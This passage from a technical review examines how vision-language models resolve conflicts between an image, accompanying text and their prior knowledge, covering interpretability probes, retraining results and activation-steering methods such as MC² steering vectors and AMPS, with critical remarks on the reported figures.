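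Li and colleagues then learned a single direction in the hidden states that separates the two instructions. They applied it to the original models without any instruction. They set the value along this direction to one number to favour the image and to another to favour the prior. The average score was 37.7%, compared with 5.9% for a random direction. Under stricter scoring, which requires the model to write both answers exactly, the score rose only from 8.2% with instructions to 17.9% with the learned direction.

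This is stronger evidence than the yellow-banana patch that a model can encode what is in the image and still answer from its prior, because editing the hidden states can change which source it follows while the photo stays the same. However, the researchers found the direction by training it to change answers, so the original models may not use it to choose between the image and the prior.

### Does image information arrive too late?

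A model may also encode image evidence too late to stop itself from recalling what it already knows. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* proposes this explanation for how models respond when a false claim in the prompt conflicts with their memory. Models tended to accept the false claim when text named the person it was about, but to answer from memory when the person appeared in a photo. The researchers argue that models need more layers to identify someone from a photo, so they don't suppress recall in time. Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't appear to close the gap.

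Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, also argue that VLMs use images late. In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, they found that the hidden states of image tokens changed little from one layer to the next, especially in the first ten, and that attention from the last token to the image peaked near the end of the network.

They then replaced the hidden states in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4 and measured the change in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The average was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They conclude that image tokens barely need processing inside the language model and are not read until near the end.

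The figure for image tokens could also be low because the model has already read everything it needs from them by layer 15. In that case, replacing their hidden states wouldn't matter, whatever the replacement contained. The same patch had a larger effect in the middle layers, averaging 0.89, which suggests that the model reads at least some image information there. The figure for text tokens is hard to compare with the one for image tokens because the text tokens include the token that produces the answer. Putting that token's early hidden state into the last layers would disrupt the output of any language model.

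Switching off 20 heads that attend strongly to the image reduced the share of captions that another model judged accurate from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about the images stayed at 68%. Shanbhag and colleagues didn't test conflicts either, so their study doesn't show that late use of the image causes models to follow their prior. The crossover results don't show this either, because LLaVA-OneVision crosses over late and still favours the photo's colour in 96% of cases.

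### When text in the prompt overrules the image

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* studies conflicts between an image and a statement in the prompt. Its dataset, CLEVR-CONFLICT, has verified correct answers and is named after CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. LLaVA-v1.6 (LLaVA-NeXT) followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts, and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Each model favors the same source in MC² as it does in CLEVR-CONFLICT.

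The researchers first used patching to find where image information enters, and identified the projector. This is unsurprising, because the image has no other route in these designs. The logit lens then showed that LLaVA's leading answer stabilizes in the middle of the network, while Qwen's flips sharply in the late layers.

Next, the researchers replaced the output of the MLPs in the layers where each model commits. This flipped 73.3% of the cases in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of those in which LLaVA had. They conclude that the choice is concentrated in these MLPs in Qwen but spread more widely in LLaVA.

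The two percentages are shares of groups of very different sizes. Qwen followed the text in at most 19.3% of all conflicts, so flipping 73.3% of those cases changes about 14% of the total. LLaVA followed the text in at most 90.8%, so flipping 23.4% of those cases changes about 21% of the total. Because Qwen usually follows the image, its text-following cases may also have been closer to a tie and so easier to flip. Comparing cases with a similar margin between the two answers would help separate this explanation from a real difference in where the models make the choice.

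The paper calls the MLP "necessary but not sufficient". Replacing its output can stop a model from following the text, so the MLP contributes to the wrong answer. But it pushes towards a language-based answer only when conflicting text has already made that answer active, so the researchers describe it as an amplifier that depends on context. "Necessary" fits Qwen better than LLaVA, which still followed the text in more than three-quarters of its cases after the replacement.

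*Instruction Anchors* (2026) also gives the MLPs a secondary role. It reports that when a model receives conflicting inputs and an instruction about which to follow, deep attention layers resolve the conflict according to the instruction, while the MLP layers show "semantic inertia". Both accounts would fit a process in which attention brings the rival answers to the last token and the MLPs then strengthen one of them. However, CLEVR-CONFLICT measures which source the model prefers, while *Instruction Anchors* measures how the model carries out an instruction.

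The CLEVR-CONFLICT paper also introduces an offset vector that, when added at run time, pushes answers towards either the image or the text without retraining. The paper reports that its findings extend to ordinary photos from the COCO dataset.

### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

A model might also follow the caption because it never detects that the caption and image disagree. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, separate detecting a conflict from resolving it. They created 5,600 images of coloured shapes and captioned each with the wrong colour, such as a blue circle captioned "an image of a red circle". They studied LLaVA-OneVision-7B because it followed the image and the caption more evenly than the other two models they tried, although it leans clearly towards text in MC².

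The researchers trained linear probes on the last token to detect whether an input contained a conflict. A probe could score well without detecting conflicts if it memorised particular colours or checked only whether the caption mentioned a colour. The researchers therefore tested the probes on colours that weren't in the training data, and the examples without a conflict included captions with the correct colour, with no colour, and with a colour that belonged to another shape. The probes were highly accurate from layer 10 onwards.

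When the probe's signal was strong, the model could favour the image, favour the caption or be almost undecided. The signal was strongest and most consistent when the model was undecided, and weaker on average when the model strongly favoured either answer. The probe may therefore be partly detecting uncertainty between two colours. The control examples don't rule this out, because they gave the model only one plausible answer.

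Nguyen and colleagues also measured attention from the last token to the caption's colour word. The difference between inputs with and without a conflict peaked in earlier layers than the difference between image-supported and text-supported answers. They interpret this as the model detecting a conflict before resolving it. One would also expect this order from the comparisons themselves, since the first depends on the input and the second on the model's eventual answer. The researchers present the evidence as correlational and recommend testing whether an intervention can change detection without changing resolution.

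*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) reports that a single probe can recognise a wider range of conflicts while a model writes out its reasoning, including those between image and text, image and prior, and prior and text. The paper notes that the three conflicts may still have different mechanisms. A monitor could use such a probe to alert the user that the inputs disagree.

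### What would count as a real perceptual failure

A wrong answer is a perceptual failure in the strict sense if the image tokens lack the relevant detail. A fair test of the hidden states then shouldn't recover that detail, and the model should also do badly when nothing competes with the image. For the blue banana, researchers could crop the photo to a patch of peel and ask for its colour without mentioning a banana. If the model answers "blue" for the patch but "yellow" for the whole fruit, it can perceive the colour, and its prior that bananas are yellow is the likely cause of the mistake.

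*Seeing but Not Believing* finds that models often perceive the relevant evidence even when they answer wrongly. It infers this from the deeper layers' attention to the right part of the image. This attention makes it less likely that the model overlooked the region, but a model can attend to a blurred street sign and still be unable to read it.

Strict perceptual failures seem rare for large, simple features. The reconstructions by Li and colleagues lost the altered detail in only 2% to 8% of cases, and some of those losses may have come from the image generator. The three models got almost every question about the animals wrong, so missing information can explain only a small part of their errors. The perceptual failure rate would be higher if the definition included failing to count legs that are present in the hidden states, but it is unknown how much higher, because the redrawn pictures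 don't show whether the model ever represents the number.

Some of the other errors occur because the model lacks knowledge, not because its prior overrules the image. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?* that VLMs also struggle when a question requires knowledge beyond what is directly visible. For example, a model may recognise a building but not know when it opened.

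Perception fails more often when the model must count carefully or the photo is poor, as with the counting questions in MC² and the blurred photos. Vision encoders can also discard small objects and fine textures before the language model receives anything. None of these studies measured how often perception fails on the photos people ordinarily upload.

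## How training creates the preference and how far retraining changes it

Researchers have looked for the origin of the preference in training because VLMs are not explicitly designed to follow a caption over a photo. Their proposed explanations are that models train on far more text than images, that models can answer many training questions from one input alone, and that different model families train on different data. All are plausible, but the evidence that further training can change a preference is much stronger than the evidence for how it arose.

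### The imbalance between text and images

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, then train it on a much smaller set of examples that include images. Deng and colleagues suggest that this imbalance could explain why the models they tested relied so heavily on text, and they support the suggestion with a theorem.

Suppose the training data contain *N* text-only examples and *M* multimodal ones. The theorem assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over all of them at once, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong an output is:

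$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N+M}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{\text{text}}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i^{\text{multi}}(\theta)\right]$$

With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected losses on new examples then have these upper limits:

$$L_{\text{text}} \lesssim \varepsilon_{\text{text}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + g, \qquad L_{\text{multi}} \lesssim \varepsilon_{\text{multi}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + g$$

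Here $\varepsilon_{\text{text}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{multi}}$ are the lowest losses the model could reach if it handled only the corresponding kind of data. The term $g$ is the error from a limited number of examples, and it is the same in both limits. The cross-modal error $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the largest difference between the two expected losses across all permitted parameter settings.

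If the training data has nine text-only examples for every multimodal one, the limit on error for text includes 10% of the cross-modal error, and the limit for multimodal data includes 90% of it. Because most examples are text-only, training can reach a low average error while the model still does badly on multimodal examples. Deng and colleagues conclude that this may lead models to favour text.

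Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material of Words or Vision*, list the assumptions behind the theorem. Examples of each kind come independently from a fixed distribution, the model's weight matrices stay within fixed limits, the loss is bounded, and neither the loss nor the activation function changes too abruptly. The theorem also assumes that the model outputs a single number instead of text. The least realistic assumption is that the model learns from both kinds of data together, because most VLMs learn from text first and images later. A formula that contains only the sizes of the two data sets can't capture the effect of that order.

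The step from the theorem to a preference for text is also weak. A higher upper limit on a loss doesn't mean that the loss is higher. The limit may even be close to useless here, because $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ covers every permitted setting of the parameters, including any that handle text well and images very badly. $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ could then be almost as large as the maximum possible loss.

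A high loss on multimodal data isn't the same as a preference. The theorem doesn't cover conflicts between image and text, and a model could do badly on captioned photos because it misreads the photos. In their abstract, Deng and colleagues write only that the bias "may stem from" the imbalance, which is about as much as the theorem supports. They also describe the imbalance as typical of most VLMs, so it can't by itself explain why Qwen2.5-VL and the larger InternVL3 models lean towards the image in MC².

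### Questions that need only one input

A model may also learn to neglect an input if its training questions rarely require it. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MC², takes this explanation from earlier research.

Suppose a training set often asks for the colour of a banana, and the answer is nearly always "yellow". A model can learn to give "yellow" a probability of 95% from the question alone. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is then only about 0.05. The gradient on the logit of "yellow" has magnitude 1 − 0.95, or 0.05, which is a tenth of what it would be if the model had given "yellow" a probability of 50%. So once the model has learned the shortcut, these examples do little to train it to use the photo.

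Deng and colleagues showed that such shortcuts exist by asking models the everyday-photo questions with an irrelevant encyclopedia passage in place of the photo. GPT-4o answered 18.7% correctly, Claude Sonnet 24.4% and Molmo-7B-D 35.4%. The share of guessable questions could be higher, since a model may decline to guess. The check covered only test questions, so it doesn't measure how many shortcuts the training data contained or what the models learned from them.

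Shortcuts don't always favour text either. A model can do well by reading only the captions if the training captions always match the photos, but it does better by ignoring the accompanying text if that text is usually irrelevant. The banana shortcut strengthens the model's prior, not its trust in captions. Models usually follow a photo over their prior when no caption is present, so shortcuts of that kind can't fully explain why LLaVA models follow captions.

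### Different data in different families

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a Vision Ratio more than three times that of Qwen2-VL-7B, although the two have the same number of parameters. Different training data could explain the gap. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Fixed Biases*, controlled for the difficulty of each input and still found a difference between the Qwen and LLaVA families. When equally uncertain about the image and the text, the Qwen models leaned towards the image, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

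Even within the Qwen family, though, the ranking depends on the measure. On coloured shapes, Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, the opposite of the MC² result. The researchers attribute this to Qwen2-VL's ability to read those images. They report that Qwen2.5-VL still had the stronger preference for images once they allowed for uncertainty.

Model families differ in their vision encoders, language models and image preparation as well as their training data. As described earlier, when Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the LLaVA style, the model switched from favouring images to favouring text, slightly more strongly than LLaVA-v1.6-7B does. Image preparation may therefore explain at least part of the difference between families. Lee and colleagues point out that a fuller test would train matched models that differ only in image preparation. Testing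 the data explanation would likewise require models that differ only in their training data.

### Training models against their preference

It is easier to test whether more training changes a finished model's preference. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuning each against its original preference. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, which follows the text in most MC² conflicts, towards the image, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text.

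The preference changed faster when the researchers increased the share of training questions that came with both an image and a text passage. They recommend including more such questions when training VLMs built on language models, in a proportion that suits the task. The trend makes sense, because a question without a conflicting passage does little to penalise the old preference. The researchers show the results in a graph without giving exact values in the text, so it is hard to say how much data a given change requires.

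Qwen2.5-VL's two sizes can be compared within one family, but a single pair can't establish a general effect of size. Larger models in a family also tend to prefer the image more strongly, so retraining may have to shift their preference by a larger amount. A slower change in a larger model therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that its preference is harder to train away.

### Teaching models to doubt the text

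Deng and colleagues used fine-tuning to make models less likely to follow misleading text. They prepared 1,000 examples, divided equally between text-only questions, ordinary photo questions, and photo questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. The photo questions came from the same dataset as the everyday-photo test but didn't overlap with the test. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B for three passes through the examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

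The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after this training.

| Task | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, corrupted text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, matching text | Qwen2-VL-7B, corrupted text | Qwen2-VL-7B, matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos | 28.7 → 71.3 | 92.3 → 87.6 | 50.8 → 82.7 | 92.8 → 87.0 |
| Documents | 10.0 → 42.8 | 90.8 → 75.5 | 57.5 → 84.3 | 95.1 → 93.1 |
| Maths | 19.7 → 23.5 | 74.8 → 68.7 | 28.9 → 40.3 | 77.8 → 74.0 |
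| Website brands | 62.5 → 69.5 | 77.6 → 78.3 | 86.5 → 88.8 | 88.9 → 90.1 |

These gains are large for so little data. On everyday photos with corrupted text, Qwen2-VL-7B came within two points of its accuracy with no added text. Much of the improvement carried over to documents, which look very different from the training photos. It carried over least to maths, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to the maths questions being less like those used in training.

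On website brands, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy improved most with irrelevant text, from 16.3% to 69.1%. Its gain with corrupted text is uncertain because the main paper gives a starting accuracy of 55.3%, while the supplement gives 62.5%.

The drawback is that the models benefit less from correct text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell 15 points on documents with matching text, but stayed well above the 52.2% it scored with no added text. The training mix also needs text-only examples. When the researchers left these out and kept the total number of examples the same, the model could start rejecting text indiscriminately.

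The fine-tuned models still relied on text in some cases. When the photo and the text led to different answers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had originally chosen the text's answer about 86% of the time, whether the text was correct or corrupted. After training on everyday photos, it did so 60% of the time with correct text and 20% with corrupted text. It may have learned to check the text against the photo. But when correct text and a photo lead to different answers, the model has usually misread the photo, and it may well be uncertain about it. It could instead have learned only to fall back on the text when it is uncertain about the photo.

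The result of this trial fits the imbalance explanation, since four-fifths of the examples were multimodal. Some of those examples also taught the model directly that the text could be wrong, however, which could also explain the change. A better test of the imbalance would add ordinary photo questions with no misleading text and see whether the preference still changed.

### Choosing which conflicts to train on

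Some conflicts make better training examples than others. Relative uncertainty helps to identify them, and researchers calculate it from the entropies $H_{\text{text}}$ and $H_{\text{image}}$:

$$\Delta H = \frac{2\,(H_{\text{text}} - H_{\text{image}})}{H_{\text{text}} + H_{\text{image}}}$$

The result is positive when the model's entropy is lower with the image than with the text. The earlier mug photo and roundabout caption had entropies of 0.10 and 0.67, which gives about 1.5 on a scale from −2 to 2. For many models, that would be an easy case, in which one input clearly dominates. Boundary cases lie near the balance point, where the model follows each input about equally often.

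*Beyond Fixed Biases* found that training on boundary cases generalises better than training on easy ones. It also reports that this training makes the model switch less between the two answers from layer to layer.

A likely reason is that easy cases teach the model little about weighing the two inputs. If the aim is to make it follow photos and it already gives "red" a 98% probability, training has almost nothing to correct. If the text dominates because the photo is too blurry to read, training the model to answer "red" mostly teaches it to guess. In a boundary case neither input dominates, so a small change in how the model weighs them can change its answer.

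The drawback is that developers would have to test each model on each input to find its boundary cases, because the balance point varies between models and datasets. Deng and colleagues didn't select their examples this way, so it would be worth testing whether boundary cases improve the weak transfer to maths.

### Order effects mostly survive

Lee and colleagues tried two kinds of training to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B treat a passage the same way whether it arrives as text or as an image.

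In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce a given answer. Lee and colleagues used 2,620 examples. Of these, 1,834 came from NQ-SWAP and paired a question with an image of a passage containing a false answer, and the model had to give the true one. The other 786 came from MMM-Fact, a fact-checking dataset, and paired images with claims that contradict them.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers built 1,834 pairs from NQ-SWAP, marking the true answer as preferred and the answer in the image as rejected.

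They tested both on ConflictQA, with one passage as text and a conflicting one as an image. The table shows the image-over-text gap, which is negative when the model follows the text more. The starting values differ slightly between the two trials.

| Training | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −68.97 → −67.07 | +73.82 → +52.04 |
| Preference optimisation | −68.89 → −88.08 | +68.47 → +65.57 |

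Supervised fine-tuning reduced both gaps, but only slightly when the image came first. Reversing the order moved the gap by about 143 points before training and still moved it by 119 afterwards. Preference optimisation increased this effect because it pushed the model much further towards text when the image came first.

This is probably partly because both NQ-SWAP sets trained the model to reject false images, but neither included false passages in plain text. That should make images less persuasive, but it doesn't train the model to treat images and plain text alike. The comparison also doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is the better method in general, because it used extra data and a higher learning rate.

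When the model was given a single passage as an image, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate at which it followed a misleading passage from 92.89% to 83.26%. The rate for a reliable passage rose from 80.36% to 83.93%, so the training did more than suppress images. The gap between image and text in this single-passage setting also shrank by a little over two points, from a starting gap of less than four.

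In the two-passage test, both passages are false and the model's remembered answer is correct. The published rates imply that the untrained model consistently followed one passage or the other in about 86% of cases. If the trained model did so about equally often in both orders, its rate was about 72%. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from greater reliance on memory, which is right in this test but would be wrong if the model's memory were out of date.

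### What would identify the original cause

These trials show that training can shift a preference, but not that the original training data caused it. Fine-tuning might also override a preference that came from the vision encoder or the way images are prepared. Lee and colleagues still describe the origin of the instability they found as an open question.

To identify the cause, researchers would have to train several VLMs with the same starting language model, encoder and image preparation, changing one feature of the data at a time. If the imbalance matters, adding text-only examples should increase the preference for text even when the multimodal examples stay the same. If shortcuts matter, replacing questions that need only one input with questions that need both should change the preference even when the amount of data stays the same. Swapping the LLaVA and Qwen training data would show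 how much of the difference between the families comes from data.

Researchers could also measure the preference at intervals during training, with the image and text in both orders. If a model favours captions as soon as it can read photos reliably, the preference probably comes from the language model. If the preference appears only later, the multimodal examples are the more likely cause.

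## Steering vectors and the problem of strength

Fine-tuning affects all of a model's later answers, but a steering vector doesn't change the weights, so a user could push the model towards the photo for one question and towards the caption for the next. Zhang and colleagues, who built MC², designed a vector for this purpose. It works well on some models and inputs, but the same steering strength can change one answer, leave another unchanged and turn a third into nonsense.

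### Building the vector from two instructions

The model processes each conflict twice. In one run, an instruction tells it to answer from the image, and in the other, to answer from the text. For the mug, the photo, the caption "This mug is blue" and the question would be the same both times. At each layer, the researchers save the hidden state of the last input token. They subtract the image-instructed state from the text-instructed one and average the result over *N* conflicts:

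$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{text}} - h_i^{\text{image}}\right)$$

The subtraction cancels much of what the two runs share, such as the mug and the question. Averaging over many conflicts then reduces whatever is specific to one of them. The remaining vector points from "follow the image" towards "follow the text". Building it requires no correct answers, because the contrast comes from the instructions.

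The researchers calculate *u* separately for each layer and choose a layer where the difference is large and varies little from one conflict to the next. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 20 to 23 fit this description. They then multiply *u* by a weight *w* to get the steering vector *s*:

$$s = w\,u, \qquad w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{text}}\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. At each step of writing the answer, the researchers add *s* to the hidden states of all tokens at the chosen layer, or subtract it to steer towards the image. Because they calculate the vector in advance, steering adds almost no time. On MC², the average answer took 2.00 seconds with steering and 1.99 without.

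The vector doesn't require much data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the text-supported answer in 62.2% of conflicts when steered with a vector built from 25 samples, and in 63.6% with one built from 250. The kind of question in the samples matters more. The figure was 70.0% with a vector built only from questions about mood, and 47.4% with one built only from counting questions.

### How far the vector moves a hidden state

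If the average text-instructed hidden state has a length of 100 and *u* has a length of 8, the weight *w* is 100 / 8 = 12.5, and the steering vector has a length of 12.5 × 8 = 100. The steering vector is always as long as the average text-instructed hidden state, because *w* is that state's length divided by the length of *u*.

In this example, steering moves every state by 100, while changing the instruction moved the average state by 8. Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. If *s* is perpendicular to a state of length 100, the sum has a length of √(100² + 100²), or about 141, and points 45 degrees away from the original. Models of this kind rescale each hidden state before it enters an attention or MLP block, so the original content, including the mug and its colour, reaches the next block at about 71% of its former size, and the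 rest of the input is the steering vector, which is the same for every token and every question.

Zhang and colleagues set the steering vector's length using the last token but add it to every token. A token whose hidden state has a length of only 50 receives a vector twice that long.

The scaling can also amplify a poorly defined direction. If an instruction affects each conflict differently, the differences partly cancel and *u* might have a length of only 2. The weight then rises to 50, so the method steers the model as strongly as it would with a clear direction. This could contribute to the method's failure on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues explain that this model follows instructions about the two inputs too poorly to yield a meaningful direction.

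### Gains on MC²

The researchers steered four models either against their usual modality preference or further towards it. They compared the steering vector with three kinds of prompt: an instruction to follow the target modality, a request to reason step by step, and four worked examples. The table shows the percentage of answers that the target modality supports.

| Model | Target modality | No steering | Best of the three prompts | Steering vector |
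|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3 | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |

The vector more than tripled Qwen2-VL-7B's image-supported answers, but the model still failed to follow the image in just over half of the conflicts. In the other three models, the vector beat the best prompt by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

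Some of the comparison figures are questionable. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the paper gives the plain instruction to follow the text a score of 37.7%, the same share of text-supported answers it reports when the model was told to follow the *image*. A later paper reprints this baseline by task, and all eight values match the image-instructed run. The instruction to follow the text may therefore have worked better than the comparison suggests. LLaVA-OneVision-7B starts at 37.5% in this comparison but at 20.9% in the main MC² results, so the steering trials may have used a different set-up.

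To see how the vector works, Zhang and colleagues examined an example in which the photo shows wicker chairs but the text describes them as wood. Steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text increased its attention to the text in the following layers. A single example can't show that this shift in attention caused the model's answer to change.

### Smaller and uneven gains on other tasks

On tasks beyond MC², the vector usually helped less. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the image on maths problems with figures, counting questions and questions about where things are. Its accuracy was 62.3%, 76.6% and 53.2%, which is 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than with an instruction. The comparison includes no score for the model without steering or an instruction, so it doesn't show how much steering adds to ordinary performance.

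They also steered the model towards the text when it translated captions between English and Turkish, to stop it from adding details from the photo. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The vector beat the instruction by 0.75 points for translation into Turkish and 0.91 for translation into English. They report a gain of 1.33 in the paper's text, but their table doesn't support that figure.

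Steering can help much more with some types of question than with others. One part of PhD, a benchmark of questions about photos, adds misleading text, such as a description of a ceramic knife next to a photo of a metal one. Steering Qwen2-VL-7B towards the image raised its average accuracy on this part from 6.0% to 18.4%. About 70% of that gain came from questions about objects, where accuracy rose from 8.0% to 51.5%. Accuracy on attributes stayed at 10.0%, below the 14.5% achieved with an instruction, and accuracy on counting fell from 6.0% to 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single vector can't capture the details that matter for an individual question.

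Steering raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy from 0.7% to 4.8% when the added text was misleading, so the model was still wrong more than 95% of the time. With irrelevant text, steering raised its accuracy from 11.4% to 25.0%.

In the tests above, the researchers decided in advance which input the model should follow. They also tested a procedure that selects the input automatically. They degraded either the image or the text in each conflict, then removed each input in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The procedure steered towards the input whose removal caused the larger fall, which was the intact one in 85.3% of cases. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%, compared with 62.7% when the researchers supplied the right choice. The procedure adapts the steering direction to each conflict but doesn't change the strength.

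### Raising the strength until the output breaks

Zhang and colleagues varied the strength by multiplying *s* by a number between 0.125 and 3. The table's second column uses the earlier arithmetic to show how much of a hidden state's original content remains after rescaling if the vector is perpendicular to the state. The other columns give some of Zhang and colleagues' results, as the percentage of answers that the target modality supports. The target is the image for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the text for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

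| Steering strength | Original content left (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97 | 45.5 | 44.1 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 51.8 | 49.4 |
| 1 | 71 | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| 1.5 | 55 | 32.6 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 45 | 3.9 | 45.8 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.0 | 7.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores highest at a strength of 1.5 among the values tested, 12 points above its score at the default. The same setting leaves LLaVA-OneVision-7B below its unsteered score. Matching the vector's length to that of the hidden states therefore doesn't give it the same effect across models. In later tests, Pan and colleagues cut the vector to a quarter of its default strength on most benchmarks to keep Qwen3-VL-8B's answers stable, and over half of InternVL3-8B's image-steered answers on MC² matched neither source.

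At high strengths, the models suffer generation collapse, in which the output becomes repetitive, empty or meaningless. The Vision Ratio can obscure this because it leaves out answers that match neither input. In the earlier example, a model with 30 image-supported answers and 50 text-supported ones had a ratio of 37.5%. If steering turned 30 of the text-supported answers into gibberish, the ratio would rise to 60%, even though the model would follow the image no more often. Reports of steering should therefore include the share of all answers that each input supports.

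LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score also fell gradually, from 56.5% at a strength of 1.25 to 32.6% at 1.5, 12.1% at 1.75 and 3.9% at 2.0. If every input failed at the same strength, the score would drop all at once. The gradual decline suggests that some inputs tolerate much more steering than others.

In *AMPS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 samples in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially favoured either the image or the text, and steered the model towards the other one. They kept the direction of the vector fixed and gradually increased its strength. Moderate steering changed the model's preference, but beyond a certain strength the quality of the output dropped sharply. That threshold differed between samples and was lower when the image and text conflicted strongly, which is when the choice of input matters most.

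### Predicting a separate vector for each input

In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) had already developed a way to adapt the vector itself. They worked on safety, where the right response depends on the request. A model should refuse to help with hacking, but it may need to refer someone asking for financial advice to an expert. A single average vector can't steer the model towards both responses equally well.

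For each training input *X*, the researchers add one continuation that shows the wanted behaviour and another that shows the unwanted behaviour. They subtract the resulting hidden states of the last token at one layer:

$$z_X = h(X^{+}) - h(X^{-})$$

For a new request, the system doesn't know in advance which continuations are suitable. The researchers therefore train a small network *g* to predict $z_X$ from $c_X$, the hidden state of the last token of the original request. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one:

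$$\min_g\; \text{mean}_X\,\lVert z_X - g(c_X)\rVert^2$$

When the model answers a new request, the method adds $\alpha\, g(c_X)$ to the hidden state of each token it generates, where α is the steering strength. The network $g$ has two layers, with 100 units between its input and output, and takes about a minute or less to train.

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and a benchmark of 1,531 requests, with 20% held out for testing. In each request, the image contains the name of a harmful or sensitive activity. In the table, the unsafe score is the share of responses that a safety classifier flags, averaged over several thresholds. The referral column covers only legal, financial and health questions. Another language model rated the quality of the responses.

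| Added vector | Unsafe score | Share referring to an expert | Quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Average of all contrasts | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Average of refusal contrasts only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Predicted for each input | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |

The predicted vectors gave the best results for both kinds of request. They were only slightly better than an average vector built for refusal at preventing unsafe responses, but much better at producing referrals.

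The random vector, used as a control, reduced the unsafe score by a third, although its direction had nothing to do with safety. Disturbing the hidden states can evidently make a model less likely to give a harmful answer, perhaps because it becomes less able to give a useful one. The random vector didn't increase referrals, so an increase in a specific wanted response is better evidence of successful steering than a decrease in an unwanted one. In a modality conflict, the equivalent evidence is an increase in answers from the target modality. Zhang and colleagues measured that increase but reported no random vector for comparison.

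Predicted vectors can also damage the output. In one example from Parekh and colleagues, the steered response contained nothing harmful but was unrelated to the request. That response counts as a success under an unsafe score. Quality fell noticeably once the steering strength α exceeded about 2.5, so the strength still has to be chosen even when the direction is suitable.

On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photo, steering with the average vector did worse than no steering. For one of the three groups of questions, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.4% with the average vector but rose to 83.8% with predicted vectors. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the contrasts may largely point in opposite directions and cancel when averaged. Parekh and colleagues give a more general explanation, that contrasts involving many different objects vary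 too much to average well.

This problem should be smaller for modality preference, since "answer from the image" and "answer from the text" apply to every conflict. Parekh and colleagues found that vectors built from one fixed pair of continuations were very similar across inputs, though they still reflected the topic. That helps explain why a single direction works at all on MC². With a fixed pair, a system could also run both instructions on a new input and subtract one result from the other. The small network avoids those two extra runs, but it isn't needed to find the right contrast.

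### Setting strength from the use of each input

AMPS (Adaptive Modality Preference Steering) keeps the small network and trains it to predict a suitable length for the vector as well as its direction. Huang and colleagues first estimate how much the model's output depends on each input, then use that estimate to choose the length.

They run the model normally and save its output probabilities, along with the keys and values of all the input tokens. They then add random noise to the keys and values of the image tokens and run the model again. The cross-entropy (CE) between the two sets of probabilities measures how poorly one matches the other. Its gradient shows how steeply that measure responds to small changes in the noisy keys and values. They repeat this with three samples of noise, and do the same for the text tokens. For each modality *m*, the contribution score is

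$$C_m = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{\lVert\nabla \mathrm{CE}_{m,j}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{CE}_{m,j}}$$

The modality contribution ratio for the image is its share of the total:

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{image}}}{C_{\text{image}} + C_{\text{text}}}$$

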